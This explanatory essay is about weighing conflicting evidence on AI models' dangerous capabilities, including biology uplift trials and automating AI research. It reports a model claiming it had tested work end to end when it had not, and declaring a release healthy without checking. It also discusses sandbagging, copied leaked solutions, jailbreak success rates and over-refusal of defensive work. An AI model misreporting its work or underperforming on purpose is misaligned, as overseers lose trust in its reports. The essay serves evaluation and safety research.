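The first two weights add up to 13 decibans, but together the two facts are worth only 1, less than either alone. A capable model usually needs a lot of work to finish such a project. When a model without the ability finishes, it has usually copied the answer, which is quick. In an earlier example, the doubtful grader's second pass similarly made the claim less probable.

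Srivastava and Sah require any measure of confidence to be "coherent under update", meaning that additional evidence consistent with earlier observations shouldn't reduce it. They allow confidence to fall when new evidence reveals a problem with an earlier belief. But the evaluator has to notice the problem, and someone who saw the second pass as just another success would raise their confidence when they should lower it.

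Probability theory can handle these interactions if someone supplies the probabilities of the combinations, as in the last row of the table. But five yes-or-no indicators have 32 possible combinations of results, so a complete table needs 31 separate probabilities for each hypothesis. The best argument for overall judgement is that a person reading the whole dossier can notice the one combination that matters and ignore the rest.

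### Objections to judging the dossier as a whole

The same freedom makes overall judgement hard to check. If two evaluators read the dossier on M and disagree, neither can trace the disagreement to a particular grade or rule. One may have given F1 more weight, or thought of a rival explanation that the other never considered.

It also leaves room for motivated reasoning. A developer that wants to release M has an incentive to find the leak plausible, and a critic has the opposite incentive. Separate grades force people to commit to more individual judgements, but they don't remove this bias. Safety cases have the same problem. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research showing that it is extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to write one without confirmation bias.

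A good story can mislead even an impartial reader. Adding that a contractor posted the solutions in a public repository in March makes a leak easier to imagine, but the detailed version can't be more probable than the claim that there was a leak of some kind.

Lawyers have debated the evidence for Pardo and Allen's theory. Experiments by the psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie suggest that jurors construct stories to explain the evidence, but this doesn't show that their verdicts are accurate. In *Thin empirics*, Simon (2019) tends to agree that the theory is the best account of legal proof, but complains that Pardo and Allen offer no testable hypotheses or data. *Relative plausibility and a prescriptive theory of evidence assessment* (2019) presents the theory as a promising basis for advice on weighing evidence because the idea of explanation is so intuitive. But the theory describes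 how courts decide, and it would need more detail to show how they should decide.

Comparing explanations may also differ less from reasoning with probabilities than it seems to. Pardo and Allen think that probabilities depend on explanations, because people judge how likely a hypothesis is partly by how well it would explain the evidence. Gelbach (2019), in *It's all relative*, accepts their description of what courts do but finds it consistent with Bayesian reasoning. For capability claims, both views can be right. An evaluator who wants to estimate the probability of F1 if M lacks the ability has to think of explanations for how such a model could have finished two projects.

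### Formulas against experts

Psychologists have often compared expert judgement with formulas for predicting outcomes such as whether a patient will recover or a student will do well. In what they call clinical prediction, a person considers the information about a case, sometimes discusses it with colleagues, and then makes a forecast. In mechanical prediction, a fixed procedure such as an equation combines the information.

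*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl) reviewed 136 studies that compared the accuracy of informal human judgement with that of mechanical prediction, which follows a formula or algorithm. Mechanical prediction was "almost invariably" at least as accurate. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues), a meta-analysis of studies of human health and behaviour, found that mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average, and substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

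So in more than half of the studies, the formula had no substantial advantage. But it rarely did worse, and anyone who applies it to the same information gets the same answer.

Formulas can do well even with crude weights, as the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). In one of his examples, a university's admissions committee rated applicants for graduate study in psychology, and teachers rated the same students a few years later. The committee's ratings correlated at 0.19 with the teachers' ratings, while a formula that gave equal weight to test scores, earlier grades and the quality of the student's previous university correlated at 0.48. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the committee, because only students it had admitted could receive later ratings.

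A short calculation shows why equal weights lose so little. Take two items, $x$ and $y$, with the same spread and a correlation of $\rho$ with each other. If the best formula is $2x+y$ but someone uses $x+y$, the correlation between the two totals is

$$\frac{3(1+\rho)}{\sqrt{(5+4\rho)(2+2\rho)}}.$$

With $\rho=0.5$ this is 0.98, and even with $\rho=0$ it is 0.95. The two formulas rank most cases in nearly the same order because $x$ and $y$ are often both high or both low. They differ most when the items conflict. If $x$ is +1 and $y$ is −1, the best formula gives +1 and equal weights give 0.

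Model M is a case in which the items conflict, so the good average performance of equal weights provides little reassurance.

### What carries over to capability claims

In all these studies, the researchers could score both the clinician and the formula because they knew whether the patient had recovered. For most dangerous capabilities, nobody later finds out whether the verdict was right. If a developer decides that a model has a capability, adds safeguards and sees no harm, the verdict may have been correct or the safeguards may have been unnecessary.

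The weights in many of the formulas also came from past cases with known outcomes. Evaluators of AI models have to choose weights, tables or counting rules without such a record. A committee's table is mechanical once the grades are assigned, but nobody has shown that it predicts anything. The studies therefore don't show that levelwise tallying or the rules of Uuk and colleagues are better than a careful reader's judgement. Some structured procedures, such as the analysis of competing hypotheses, don't count as mechanical prediction because they leave the conclusion to the analyst.

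The cases in these studies were also more alike. A clinic may see hundreds of patients with the same set of test results, whereas each new model is evaluated with different tests and different elicitation, and may have new ways to cheat. Paul Meehl, who began this line of research in the 1950s, recognised that unusual facts can justify overruling a formula. For example, if a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg, the prediction should be overruled. A confirmed leak of the project solutions would be a similar exception for M. However, people who are free to overrule a formula tend to find too many exceptions.

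Evaluators could still test part of this themselves, because some of their predictions can be checked. Before AISI ran a new model on the Cooling Tower simulation, for example, several people could have read the model's other results and predicted whether it would finish. AISI could also have used a simple formula to predict this. After a few dozen such tests, AISI would know which method predicted test results better. That wouldn't show which was better for judging whether a model could do harm in the real world, but evaluators who can't predict test results deserve less trust on that harder question.

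### Estimating the numbers anyway

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues argue that evaluators should estimate numbers despite the lack of data. They estimate the harm that a model could cause, which depends on attackers and defences as well as the model's capabilities. They calculate risk by multiplying the frequency of attempts, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. So far they have applied the method in depth only to cyberattacks.

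They begin with a detailed scenario, such as a criminal group attacking a particular kind of company, and break it into steps. For each part of the scenario, they estimate a value for the case without AI, using historical data where possible. They then choose a benchmark whose tasks resemble a given step and rank those tasks by difficulty.

Experts imagine that the attackers have a model that can reliably solve a given task but nothing harder, and estimate how likely the step would be to succeed. They give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. After discussing one another's answers, they may revise their own. A computer then draws thousands of values from these ranges and calculates the total risk for each draw, which gives a range for the total.

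The main argument for estimating numbers is that people can notice when the estimates are wrong. If an assessment says that a model will "significantly" increase damage from cyberattacks, almost any later figure is compatible with it. Murray and colleagues say that somebody should review the estimates if they predict a tenfold increase and consistent records show no change. Assessors can also use the numbers to find which uncertainty contributes most to the result, and so which further test would be most useful.

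One risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from experts who know both AI and the field in question, and there are few such experts. Murray and colleagues therefore also tried using language models as the experts. The trends in the language models' estimates were close to those of one of two human groups. When the language models estimated the effect of the same AI system from two similar benchmarks, their estimates were within 3.6 percentage points of each other.

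To test the human reviewers, Murray and colleagues changed three of the twelve probabilities in a scenario, along with the reasons given for them, and sent all twelve to a cybersecurity expert. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one expert and three planted errors. It shows that he could recognise deliberately wrong estimates, but not that the other nine were right. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that methods which agree may all be mistaken. They hope to register predictions before human trials, which would be a much better test.

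The method currently uses only benchmarks as indicators, because human trials and red-teaming are costly and quickly go out of date, so it could not use A1 or A2. It also assumes that benchmark scores reflect what the model can do. The present ranges therefore leave out the chance of poor elicitation or sandbagging, which Murray and colleagues say would outweigh every other source of uncertainty in the calculation if they included it.

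### Whether the calculations deserve trust

Engineers have spent longer trying to put numbers on safety arguments, with disappointing results. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined methods for calculating how confident people should be in an argument's conclusion. They knew of little evidence that any of these methods would give working engineers trustworthy results. The inventors usually supported their methods with an example that produced a plausible answer, rather than a controlled experiment or a study of past cases. Graydon and Holloway also constructed counterexamples to the methods.

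A method could work on its inventor's example and fail on another. Suppose an argument needs ten claims to be true, and the method averages the confidence in each. If nine claims have a confidence of 0.95 and the tenth is known to be false, the average is still about 0.86, although the argument no longer holds.

Multiplying the ten figures gives zero, which is correct here. But multiplication assumes that the claims are independent. If ten claims each have a probability of 0.9, multiplying them gives 0.35, although the probability that all ten are true could be as high as 0.9 if they stand or fall together. Without any assumption about how $n$ claims are related, one can say only that

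$$\max\left(0,\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i-(n-1)\right)\ \le\ P(\text{all true})\ \le\ \min_i p_i .$$

This gives a range from 0 to 0.9 for the ten claims, but the range can be useful for a short argument. Suppose F1 is a real success only if no solutions leaked, the reviewers marked the projects correctly and no staff helped. If these conditions have probabilities of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, the probability that all three hold is between 0.6 and 0.8, however they are connected.

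People who favour numbers can reply that verbal grades make the same assumptions less visibly. As the comparison of grades for M showed, anyone who says that F1 and F2 outweigh A1 and A2 has assumed something about the sizes of the steps between grades, even if they don't state them. Wittlin makes a related point about law in *Common problems of plausibility and probabilism*. Allen and Pardo criticise probability theories because nobody has an objective way to measure the strength of evidence, but Wittlin argues that their own theory has the same problem.

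This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that using words doesn't require assumptions. It doesn't answer Graydon and Holloway, who wanted evidence that the calculated results could be trusted. Numbers also wouldn't settle whether a test measures the right ability, which was one reason the DeepMind reviewers withheld numbers. And a figure such as 0.86 can make readers more confident than the word "moderate" would. Ranges reduce this last problem, but only if people report the whole range and not just its midpoint.

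### An interval for Model M

Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, explain how to report a probability as an interval. An evaluator could say that a model has a 25% to 50% chance of giving inaccurate information, rather than a 40% chance. This means the evaluator thinks inaccurate information is at least as likely as two heads in two coin tosses and no more likely than one head in one toss. Wilson and colleagues recommend also labelling the knowledge behind the interval as strong, moderate or weak. Even a careful assessment may be labelled "weak" if there was little reliable data. So people who use numbers may still need verbal grades to explain how far to trust those numbers.

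The evaluators could try this for Model M. For F1, they again give a model with the ability an even chance of the result. They give a model without it a 1% to 10% chance, to allow for a leak. F1 is then worth 7 to 17 decibans. This range and the others below are invented.

| Indicator | Lowest weight | Highest weight | Knowledge | Reason for the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1: two projects finished | +7 | +17 | Weak | Nobody has investigated the leak |
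| F2: high benchmark score | 0 | +2 | Moderate | Many weaker models have also scored high |
| A1: staff no faster | −6 | −2 | Moderate | The trial was sound but measured something else |
| A2: reports rejected | −8 | −2 | Weak | Nobody knows which reports the experts read |
| Total, if independent | −7 | +15 | | |

The range for the total includes zero, so the evidence could favour either side, and the evaluators haven't reached a verdict. They can still use the intervals to decide what to investigate next, because F1 accounts for 10 of the 22 decibans between the ends of the range, while F2 can change the total by at most 2. They can also calculate in advance how much each check could change the range.

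| What the evaluators find | Total weight in decibans | Direction of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | −7 to +15 | Open |
| The probability of F1 without the ability is at most 5% | −4 to +15 | Open |
| No solutions leaked, so F1 is worth at least 21 | +7 or more | For the claim |
| The experts never saw the finished reports, so A2 drops out | +1 to +17 | For the claim |

Partial reassurance about the leak isn't enough, even though it halves the range of probabilities that worried the evaluators. Grades could not have shown this, because F1 would probably have stayed "strong" throughout.

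The evidence can favour the claim without making it probable. Suppose A2 drops out and the evaluators began with a probability between 10% and 50% that M had the ability. Combining the two ranges gives a final probability between 12% and 98%. They would need a narrower starting range, or much stronger evidence, to say anything more useful.

Simulation can turn the intervals into a single answer, but the answer depends on what the evaluators treat as equally likely. If they treat every weight within each range in the first table as equally likely, and the four weights as independent, the total favours the claim in about 85% of draws. If for F1 they treat every probability between 1% and 10% as equally likely, instead of every weight between 7 and 17 decibans, the figure falls to about 73%. Both calculations use the same bounds, and the evaluators know nothing about the leak that would justify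 choosing one over the other.

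## Finding out why two dossiers disagree

Both the grades and the intervals left it open which way the evidence about Model M points. Combining the indicators more carefully won't help much while nobody knows why a model that finished two research projects failed to speed up staff and wrote reports that experts rejected. The evaluators can look for the reason by asking three questions in order:

1. Do both dossiers concern the same model, user, task and outcome?
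2. Does an opposing item show that the claim is false, or only that an indicator for it is unreliable?
3. Would some other hypothesis have predicted both dossiers?

The order saves work, because results about different models or different users may not conflict at all.

### Checking that the dossiers concern the same claim

Evaluators can start by noting next to each indicator the date and version of the model, who used it, what the task was and what counted as success. Two conflicting indicators can both be right if they differ on any of these details, as may be true of the opposed studies of self-replication.

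No two tests are exactly alike, so evaluators can always find some difference between them. They also need a reason to think the difference changed the result, ideally one they wrote down before seeing the results, as reviewers who use GRADE do.

The threshold can change as well as the test. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report lists updated thresholds for automating AI research and for novel weapons among the changes since the previous report. Verdicts from before and after such a change may differ even if the evidence is the same.

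### Rebutting and undercutting evidence

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways to defeat a reason for believing something. Suppose someone concludes that an object is red because it looks red. If a reliable witness says the object is white, the testimony is a rebutting defeater, which is a reason to believe the conclusion is false. If the person learns that a red lamp is shining on the object, that is an undercutting defeater. The object's appearance no longer shows what colour it is, but the lamp is no reason to think the object isn't red, because a red object would also look red under it.

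Good's rule for combining two items of evidence expresses this in numbers. If $E$ is an indicator for the claim $H$ and $D$ is a later finding, their combined weight is $W(H:D)+W(H:E\mid D)$. If $D$ is purely rebutting, $W(H:D)$ is negative and the weight of $E$ does not change. If $D$ is purely undercutting, $W(H:D)$ is zero, but $D$ moves $W(H:E\mid D)$ towards zero.

F1's weight of 13 decibans already accounts for a possible leak. Suppose that if the solutions did leak, a model with the ability would finish two projects with probability 0.9, and a model without it with probability 0.8. These figures are also invented.

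| Later finding | Its own weight | Weight of F1 afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | +13 | +13 |
| M fails a separate, moderately good test (rebutting) | −6 | +13 | +7 |
| The solutions leaked (undercutting) | 0 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

The leak weakens the case for the claim more than the failed test does, but it can't turn F1 into evidence against the claim. Critics who undercut all of a model's successes return the evaluators to their prior odds, but the critics still have to show that the model lacks the ability.

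In a comparison by grades, an undercutting finding should lower the grade of the indicator it affects. Evaluators who instead list the leak as another indicator against the claim wrongly leave F1 at "strong" and add an item to the other dossier that doesn't belong there. A single undercutting finding, such as a faulty grader, can also affect many indicators.

Later evidence can undercut an undercutting finding. If evaluators learn that the file of "leaked" solutions was created after the test, F1 regains its weight. Evaluators should therefore keep a suspended indicator on record. Some findings both undercut evidence for a capability and add evidence against it. If the experts read the reports on M's two finished projects and rejected them, F1 loses its successes, and the two projects count as further failures by M.

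An evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol contains a real case of undercutting. METR (2026) tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. The result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated some of the runs. This is a reason to trust the figure less, but it doesn't yet show whether the true horizon is longer or shorter.

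Critics of Anthropic's verdicts on research automation have mostly offered undercutting evidence too. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi complains that models now score at the top of the company's autonomy tests, so the company is "going on vibes". If that is right, Anthropic has less evidence for its judgement that a model falls short of the threshold, but the complaint doesn't show that any model has reached it.

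### A hypothesis that predicts both dossiers

If both dossiers concern the same claim and undercutting doesn't weaken either much, the evaluators may be choosing between the wrong hypotheses. Suppose a model with the ability would produce the dossier for the claim with probability 0.9 and the dossier against it with probability 0.1, and these probabilities are reversed for a model without the ability. If the dossiers are independent, the pair has a probability of 0.09 under both hypotheses, so the evidence doesn't favor either. Under a third hypothesis that gives each dossier a probability of 0.8, the pair has a probability of 0.64, about seven times as high. The third hypothesis therefore ends up more probable than each rival unless it started out less than about a seventh as probable as that rival.

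People can easily invent a hypothesis to explain the disagreement once they know the results, so a hypothesis invented that way should start with a low probability. A useful hypothesis also predicts something that nobody has checked yet and that its rivals don't predict. For example, "The model only helps users who already have some expertise" predicts that a trained biologist will gain more from it than a novice will on the same task, while "The tests were too different to compare" makes no prediction that anyone could check.

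### Biological uplift in novices and experts

Two reports from 2026 appear to disagree about whether AI models help people with dangerous biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the laboratory trial that CSIS cites as finding no significant effect. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to two groups. One group of 77 had the internet and the leading mid-2025 models without safety classifiers, and the other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Four people with the models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed the core sequence of tasks.

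The opposing claim comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", although it judged the model to be below CB-2.

Some of Anthropic's strongest evidence came from a harmless planning exercise. Six teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, but two of the three teams without a specialist did better than every team with one. Expert graders estimated that people without AI would have needed 40 to 95 working days to produce such plans.

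| | Hong and colleagues | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Several from mid-2025 | Mythos 5, June 2026 |
| Users | Novices working alone | Mostly people with doctorates, often in teams with an expert in using AI |
| Task | Hands-on laboratory work | Plans and designs on paper |
| Outcome | Whether people finished, assessed blind | Ratings by users, reviewers and outside graders |
| People without the model | 76 | Three chemists, in one trial of ten |

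The two reports differ on all four details, so they don't contradict each other. A novice's failure in the laboratory in 2025 is compatible with a well-funded team getting valuable help in 2026.

Each side's evidence can be undercut, however. In the planning exercise every team had Mythos 5, so nobody knows how the generalists would have done without it. If the two kinds of team were equally good, generalists would take both top places one time in five, so that result is unsurprising whether Mythos 5 closed the gap or there was never much of a gap on this task.

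In another of Anthropic's exercises, five teams rated the help they received as moderate to high in most areas, but reviewers found critical gaps in every team's plan. Anthropic also acknowledges it could not test whether the model's biological designs would work.

A better design would include people working without the model. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Comparing the results would show how much people gain from the model and whether they add anything to its answers.

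### Why "not significant" doesn't mean "no effect"

The trial's main weakness is that hardly anyone in either group finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, they calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

If the models had doubled the odds, the trial would still have had a 64% chance of finding no significant effect, compared with about 95% if the models had no effect. The likelihood ratio is 0.64/0.95, or about 0.67, which is less than 2 decibans of evidence against a doubling. The actual counts are more informative, because only four of the nine people who finished had access to the models. The table compares each possible effect with no effect.

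| True effect on the odds of finishing | Weight of "not significant" (decibans) | Weight of the actual counts (decibans) |
|---|---|---|
| Doubled | −1.7 | −3.8 |
| Tripled | −5.5 | −7.9 |

The counts are decent evidence against a tripling, weak evidence against a doubling, and only about 1 deciban of evidence against a 1.4-fold increase.

Because so few people had finished, Hong and colleagues also added an analysis that pooled all five laboratory tasks. They estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with the models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers monitored. The steps overlap heavily, since anyone who reaches a late step of a task has already passed the earlier ones, so these results are weaker evidence of a benefit than 21 independent results would be. The pooled estimate is a better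 summary, and it is consistent with no effect or even a small harm.

Before researchers can claim that a model gives no dangerous help, they have to say how much help would be dangerous. Vaccaro and colleagues advise them to set that amount in advance and then test whether the results exclude it, and give a fivefold gain as an example. The trial is reassuring by that standard, because its 95% interval for the ratio of completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which makes a fivefold gain implausible for novices with those models. But the interval includes a doubling, so the trial is much less informative if a doubling would already be dangerous.

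### A trial that would separate the explanations

At least three differences could explain how both reports can be right. Newer models may help more. Users may need expertise before a model is much use to them. Or models may help people make a plan but not carry it out, in which case Anthropic's claim is true for making plans but may be false for making weapons.

Some evidence supports each of the last two. Anthropic's chemistry testers found that the model performed at the level of the user's own expertise. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices couldn't recognise wrong answers or didn't know what to ask next. In their data, prior experience of biology did not clearly change how much people gained, but nobody in the trial had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, so we can't infer much from this about people with doctorates. On planning, CSIS reports a 4.7-fold gain in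 written protocols, which is much larger than any gain Hong and colleagues estimated for laboratory work.

The published results can't show which difference matters most, because the model, the users and the task all changed together. A new trial could use the same laboratory tasks and vary the model and the users separately, with an internet-only group for each kind of user. The explanations predict different gains:

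| Explanation | Novices, 2026 model | Biologists, 2026 model | Biologists, mid-2025 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer models help more | Large | Large | Small |
| Users need expertise | Small | Large | Large |
| Both of these | Small | Large | Small |
| Help stops at planning | Small | Small | Small |

If the trial can add only one group, it should be biologists with a 2026 model. A small gain in that group would favour the explanation that matters most for Anthropic's claim, which is that models help with planning but not with later steps.

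The trial would need many participants or a finer measure than whether each person finished. With a completion rate of 6.6% among novices without models, researchers would need about 440 people in each group for a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion. Recording how far each person got would require fewer people, though progress through the early steps is weaker evidence of danger than finishing.

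### AI research with and without people

The evidence about automating AI research conflicts in a similar way. Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026. But the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the company's internal measures show no sustained doubling of pace that it can attribute to AI, and that the model is still far from replacing Anthropic's researchers.

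Evidence from outside the company is also mixed. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished conference papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to specialised processors. The researchers who wrote the conference papers then reviewed the agents' papers. They scored one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

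The agents did all the engineering, including repairing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. The agents were much worse at deciding what to do. One planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five. Both gave up their most ambitious ideas early, on the basis of small experiments. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats and carried on in the same direction. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

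These findings are about different outcomes. Anthropic's 26% is a share of the work, its doubling is a rate of progress, and Kirgis and colleagues measured the quality of complete projects. A simple formula shows how far apart the share and the rate can be. If AI takes over a fraction $p$ of the work and does it $s$ times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before, the whole speeds up by a factor of

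$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}.$$

With $p=0.26$, the overall speedup can't exceed 1.35, even if Claude does its part instantly. To double the pace, people would also have to work about 1.5 times as fast on the remaining 74%. The calculation assumes that the 26% is a share of the time the work used to take. If some of the projects Claude leads are ones nobody would otherwise have started, the effect could be smaller still.

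The period a claim covers also matters. When METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 before release, it separated the claim that using the model would now dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic from the claim that AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. The first could be true and the second false, since Anthropic couldn't have benefited from the model before it existed. A measure of past pace is therefore weak evidence about how much the newest model will accelerate research.

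### How far the failed papers can be trusted

The rejections that Kirgis and colleagues report might be less reliable because the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the same questions in their own way. However, AI reviewers raised many of the same criticisms, and the agents' own review process never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. This only partly answers the concern, because Kirgis and colleagues can't rule out that the agents' process would have rejected any paper. Both drafts also exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which reviewers' preferences can't explain.

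A software fault made the agents lose part of their working memory, 14 times in one run and five times in the other, but it is a poor explanation of the result. If the fault had caused the failures, the first run should have gone noticeably worse, but the two papers were about equally poor and had the same kinds of flaw. Kirgis and colleagues also repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and most of the same problems appeared again.

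There are more serious doubts about how far the result extends, because the study used only two papers and Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model. They also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon begin runaway self-improvement. That scepticism could have affected how they judged the failures, but it makes their finding about engineering more credible, because that finding goes against what sceptics would expect. Of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand, nine predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

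### Engineering without judgement

All of these results would follow if current models can do most of the engineering in AI research but people still have to decide which questions and methods are worth pursuing. Claude could then lead a large share of the work at Anthropic without doubling the pace, and an agent working alone would produce a technically competent paper that nobody wants to publish. The card for Mythos 5 includes cases that fit this hypothesis. In one, the model declared a software release healthy without checking it properly, and in another it claimed to have tested its work end to end when it hadn't. Staff who know this will use some of the time they save to check the model's work.

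Two other explanations are still possible. The pace may lag behind the models because a company needs months to reorganise its work around them, or it may depend mainly on something neither people nor models can speed up, such as waiting for large experiments to finish. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the open-ended skills they tested may not be what limits progress, in which case their result would be accurate but irrelevant.

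To separate these explanations, Anthropic could randomly assign comparable projects to be led by Claude or by people, and record the time spent on engineering, on decisions and checks, and on waiting for experiments. If judgement is the obstacle, the projects led by Claude will finish the engineering sooner but lose the time they saved to corrections and wrong turns. If the company is merely slow to adapt, those projects will finish much sooner, and the overall pace should then increase. If experiments limit the pace, both groups will spend most of their time waiting and finish at about the same time.

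An outside group could test the first explanation more cheaply by repeating Kirgis and colleagues' study with one change. A researcher would decide which hypotheses the agent keeps and when it starts again, and would do nothing else. The reviewers should not know which papers had this help. If they accepted those papers, judgement would be what the agent most likely lacked.

### The conflict over Model M

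For Model M, the evaluators start with the four details. The claim is about M working alone, but A1 measured how quickly staff worked with M's help. A1 is still somewhat relevant, because a model that can run projects would probably speed staff up more often than a model that can't. The evaluators therefore keep A1 but lower its grade to weak.

If nothing else is wrong, that change breaks the deadlock. The dossier for the claim has cumulative counts of 1, 1, 2, and the dossier against it has 0, 1, 2, so the dossier for the claim now dominates if the two weak indicators have equal weight.

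The evaluators then look for undercutting evidence. A leak would remove F1, and A2 would drop out if the experts never saw the reports on the finished projects. There are four possible outcomes:

| | A2 stands | A2 drops out |
|---|---|---|
| **F1 stands** | The dossier for dominates | The dossier for dominates |
| **F1 drops out** | The dossier against dominates | Tie |

Asking the experts what they read could have settled the comparison earlier, when A1 was still moderate. Their answer now matters only if there was a leak, so the evaluators should first find out whether there was one.

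The evaluators can also consider whether M resembles the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, which would reconcile the dossiers. If so, M would finish projects whose brief already says what success looks like and fail at those that require it to choose a direction. To check this, the evaluators could ask people who don't know the results to rank the ten projects by how much each brief leaves open. If the two projects M finished ranked as the most tightly specified, that would be strong evidence for the hypothesis, because it would happen by chance only one time in 45. However, solutions to tightly specified projects may also be more likely to leak.

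The claim could still be true if the hypothesis is correct. It requires M to finish one in ten new projects, so M could meet it by finishing only tightly specified projects, if there are enough of them. The evaluators didn't state how many of the new projects may be tightly specified, so they would have to add that to the claim.

M's working records could help distinguish this hypothesis from a leak. A model usually tries several approaches that fail before it works out a solution, but it has little reason to do so if it can copy one. If M went straight to the answer in the two finished projects, a leak becomes more likely. Failed attempts would count against copying, unless M found the solution late and used it only after running out of its own ideas.

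## Deciding when the comparison stays open

The comparison for Model M still depends on a leak that nobody has investigated, and M's developer may have to decide how to protect the model before anyone investigates it. The developer can make that decision now, because it can have good reason to add safeguards even to a model that probably lacks the dangerous capability. People likewise insure houses that they believe won't burn down, because a fire would cost far more than the premium.

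### A cut-off from two costs

A developer can make two mistakes. Adding safeguards to a model that lacks the capability is a false alarm, and leaving them off a model that has it is a miss. Let $p$ be the probability that the model has the capability, $c_a$ the cost of a false alarm and $c_m$ the cost of a miss, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Adding safeguards then costs $(1-p)c_a$ on average, and leaving them off costs $p\,c_m$. The developer should add them if

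$$p\,c_m>(1-p)\,c_a,\quad\text{that is, if}\quad p>\frac{c_a}{c_a+c_m}.$$

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1%. Only this ratio matters, so the developer doesn't have to put a monetary value on either error.

In the interval calculation for M, the evaluators gave the four indicators a total weight between −7 and +15 decibans. If they also began with a probability between 10% and 50%, the final probability lies between 2% and 97%. Even the lowest probability is above the 1% cut-off, so the developer should add safeguards. The same holds whenever a miss is more than about 45 times as bad as a false alarm. If it were only 19 times as bad, the cut-off would be 5%, which falls inside the range, and the developer would still not know whether to add safeguards.

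The simple rule assumes that safeguards prevent all the harm. Suppose they prevent only a fraction $q$ of a harm $L$, and cost $c$ whether or not the model has the capability. Adding them costs $c+(1-q)pL$ on average and leaving them off costs $pL$, so the cut-off for adding them becomes $c/(qL)$. With $c=1$ and $L=100$, the cut-off is 1% for perfect safeguards, 2% for safeguards that prevent half the harm, and 10% for safeguards that prevent a tenth. If the cut-off is high because the safeguards are weak, that is a reason to improve them or hold the model back, not to release it without safeguards.

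Developers can overestimate $q$. In May 2025, Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons. But The Next Web reports that the company ran 133 million contractor chats with these classifiers off, in a gap that lasted until April 2026. Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap earlier, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's report of the same name.

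Outside tests give a rough idea of how well safeguards work. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists how often attempts to get past a model's safeguards succeed. For requests about biological weapons, the rate is 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 2.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both from November 2026. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need 11 for an even chance of success against Neon and 24 against Astra. These rates don't show whether either model could help the attacker once the safeguards had failed.

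Developers also have more than two options. Suppose M would cause a harm of 100 if it had the ability and nobody took precautions. Safeguards cause a loss of 1 and prevent 80% of the harm, while holding M back causes a loss of 10 and prevents all of it. The average losses are then $100p$ for doing nothing, $1+20p$ for safeguards and 10 for holding back.

| Probability that M has the ability | Cheapest option |
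|---|---|
| Below 1.25% | Release without safeguards |
| 1.25% to 45% | Release with safeguards |
| Above 45% | Hold back |

M's range of 2% to 97% excludes only the first option, so the evaluators know enough to require safeguards but can't say whether safeguards will be sufficient.

### What the rule needs

The developer needs some view of the harms involved, and the harm from a false alarm is easy to overlook. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned that the safeguards on its Astra model could slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. A false alarm therefore weakens security if defenders leave flaws unfixed because a model refuses to help them.

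The cut-off also depends on whose losses the developer counts. Suppose a miss causes 99 units of loss, of which the company would bear only 9 and the public the rest. A company that counted only its own losses would set the cut-off at 10% instead of 1%. It could honestly follow the rule and still add safeguards too late, which is a good reason for someone outside the company to set the ratio.

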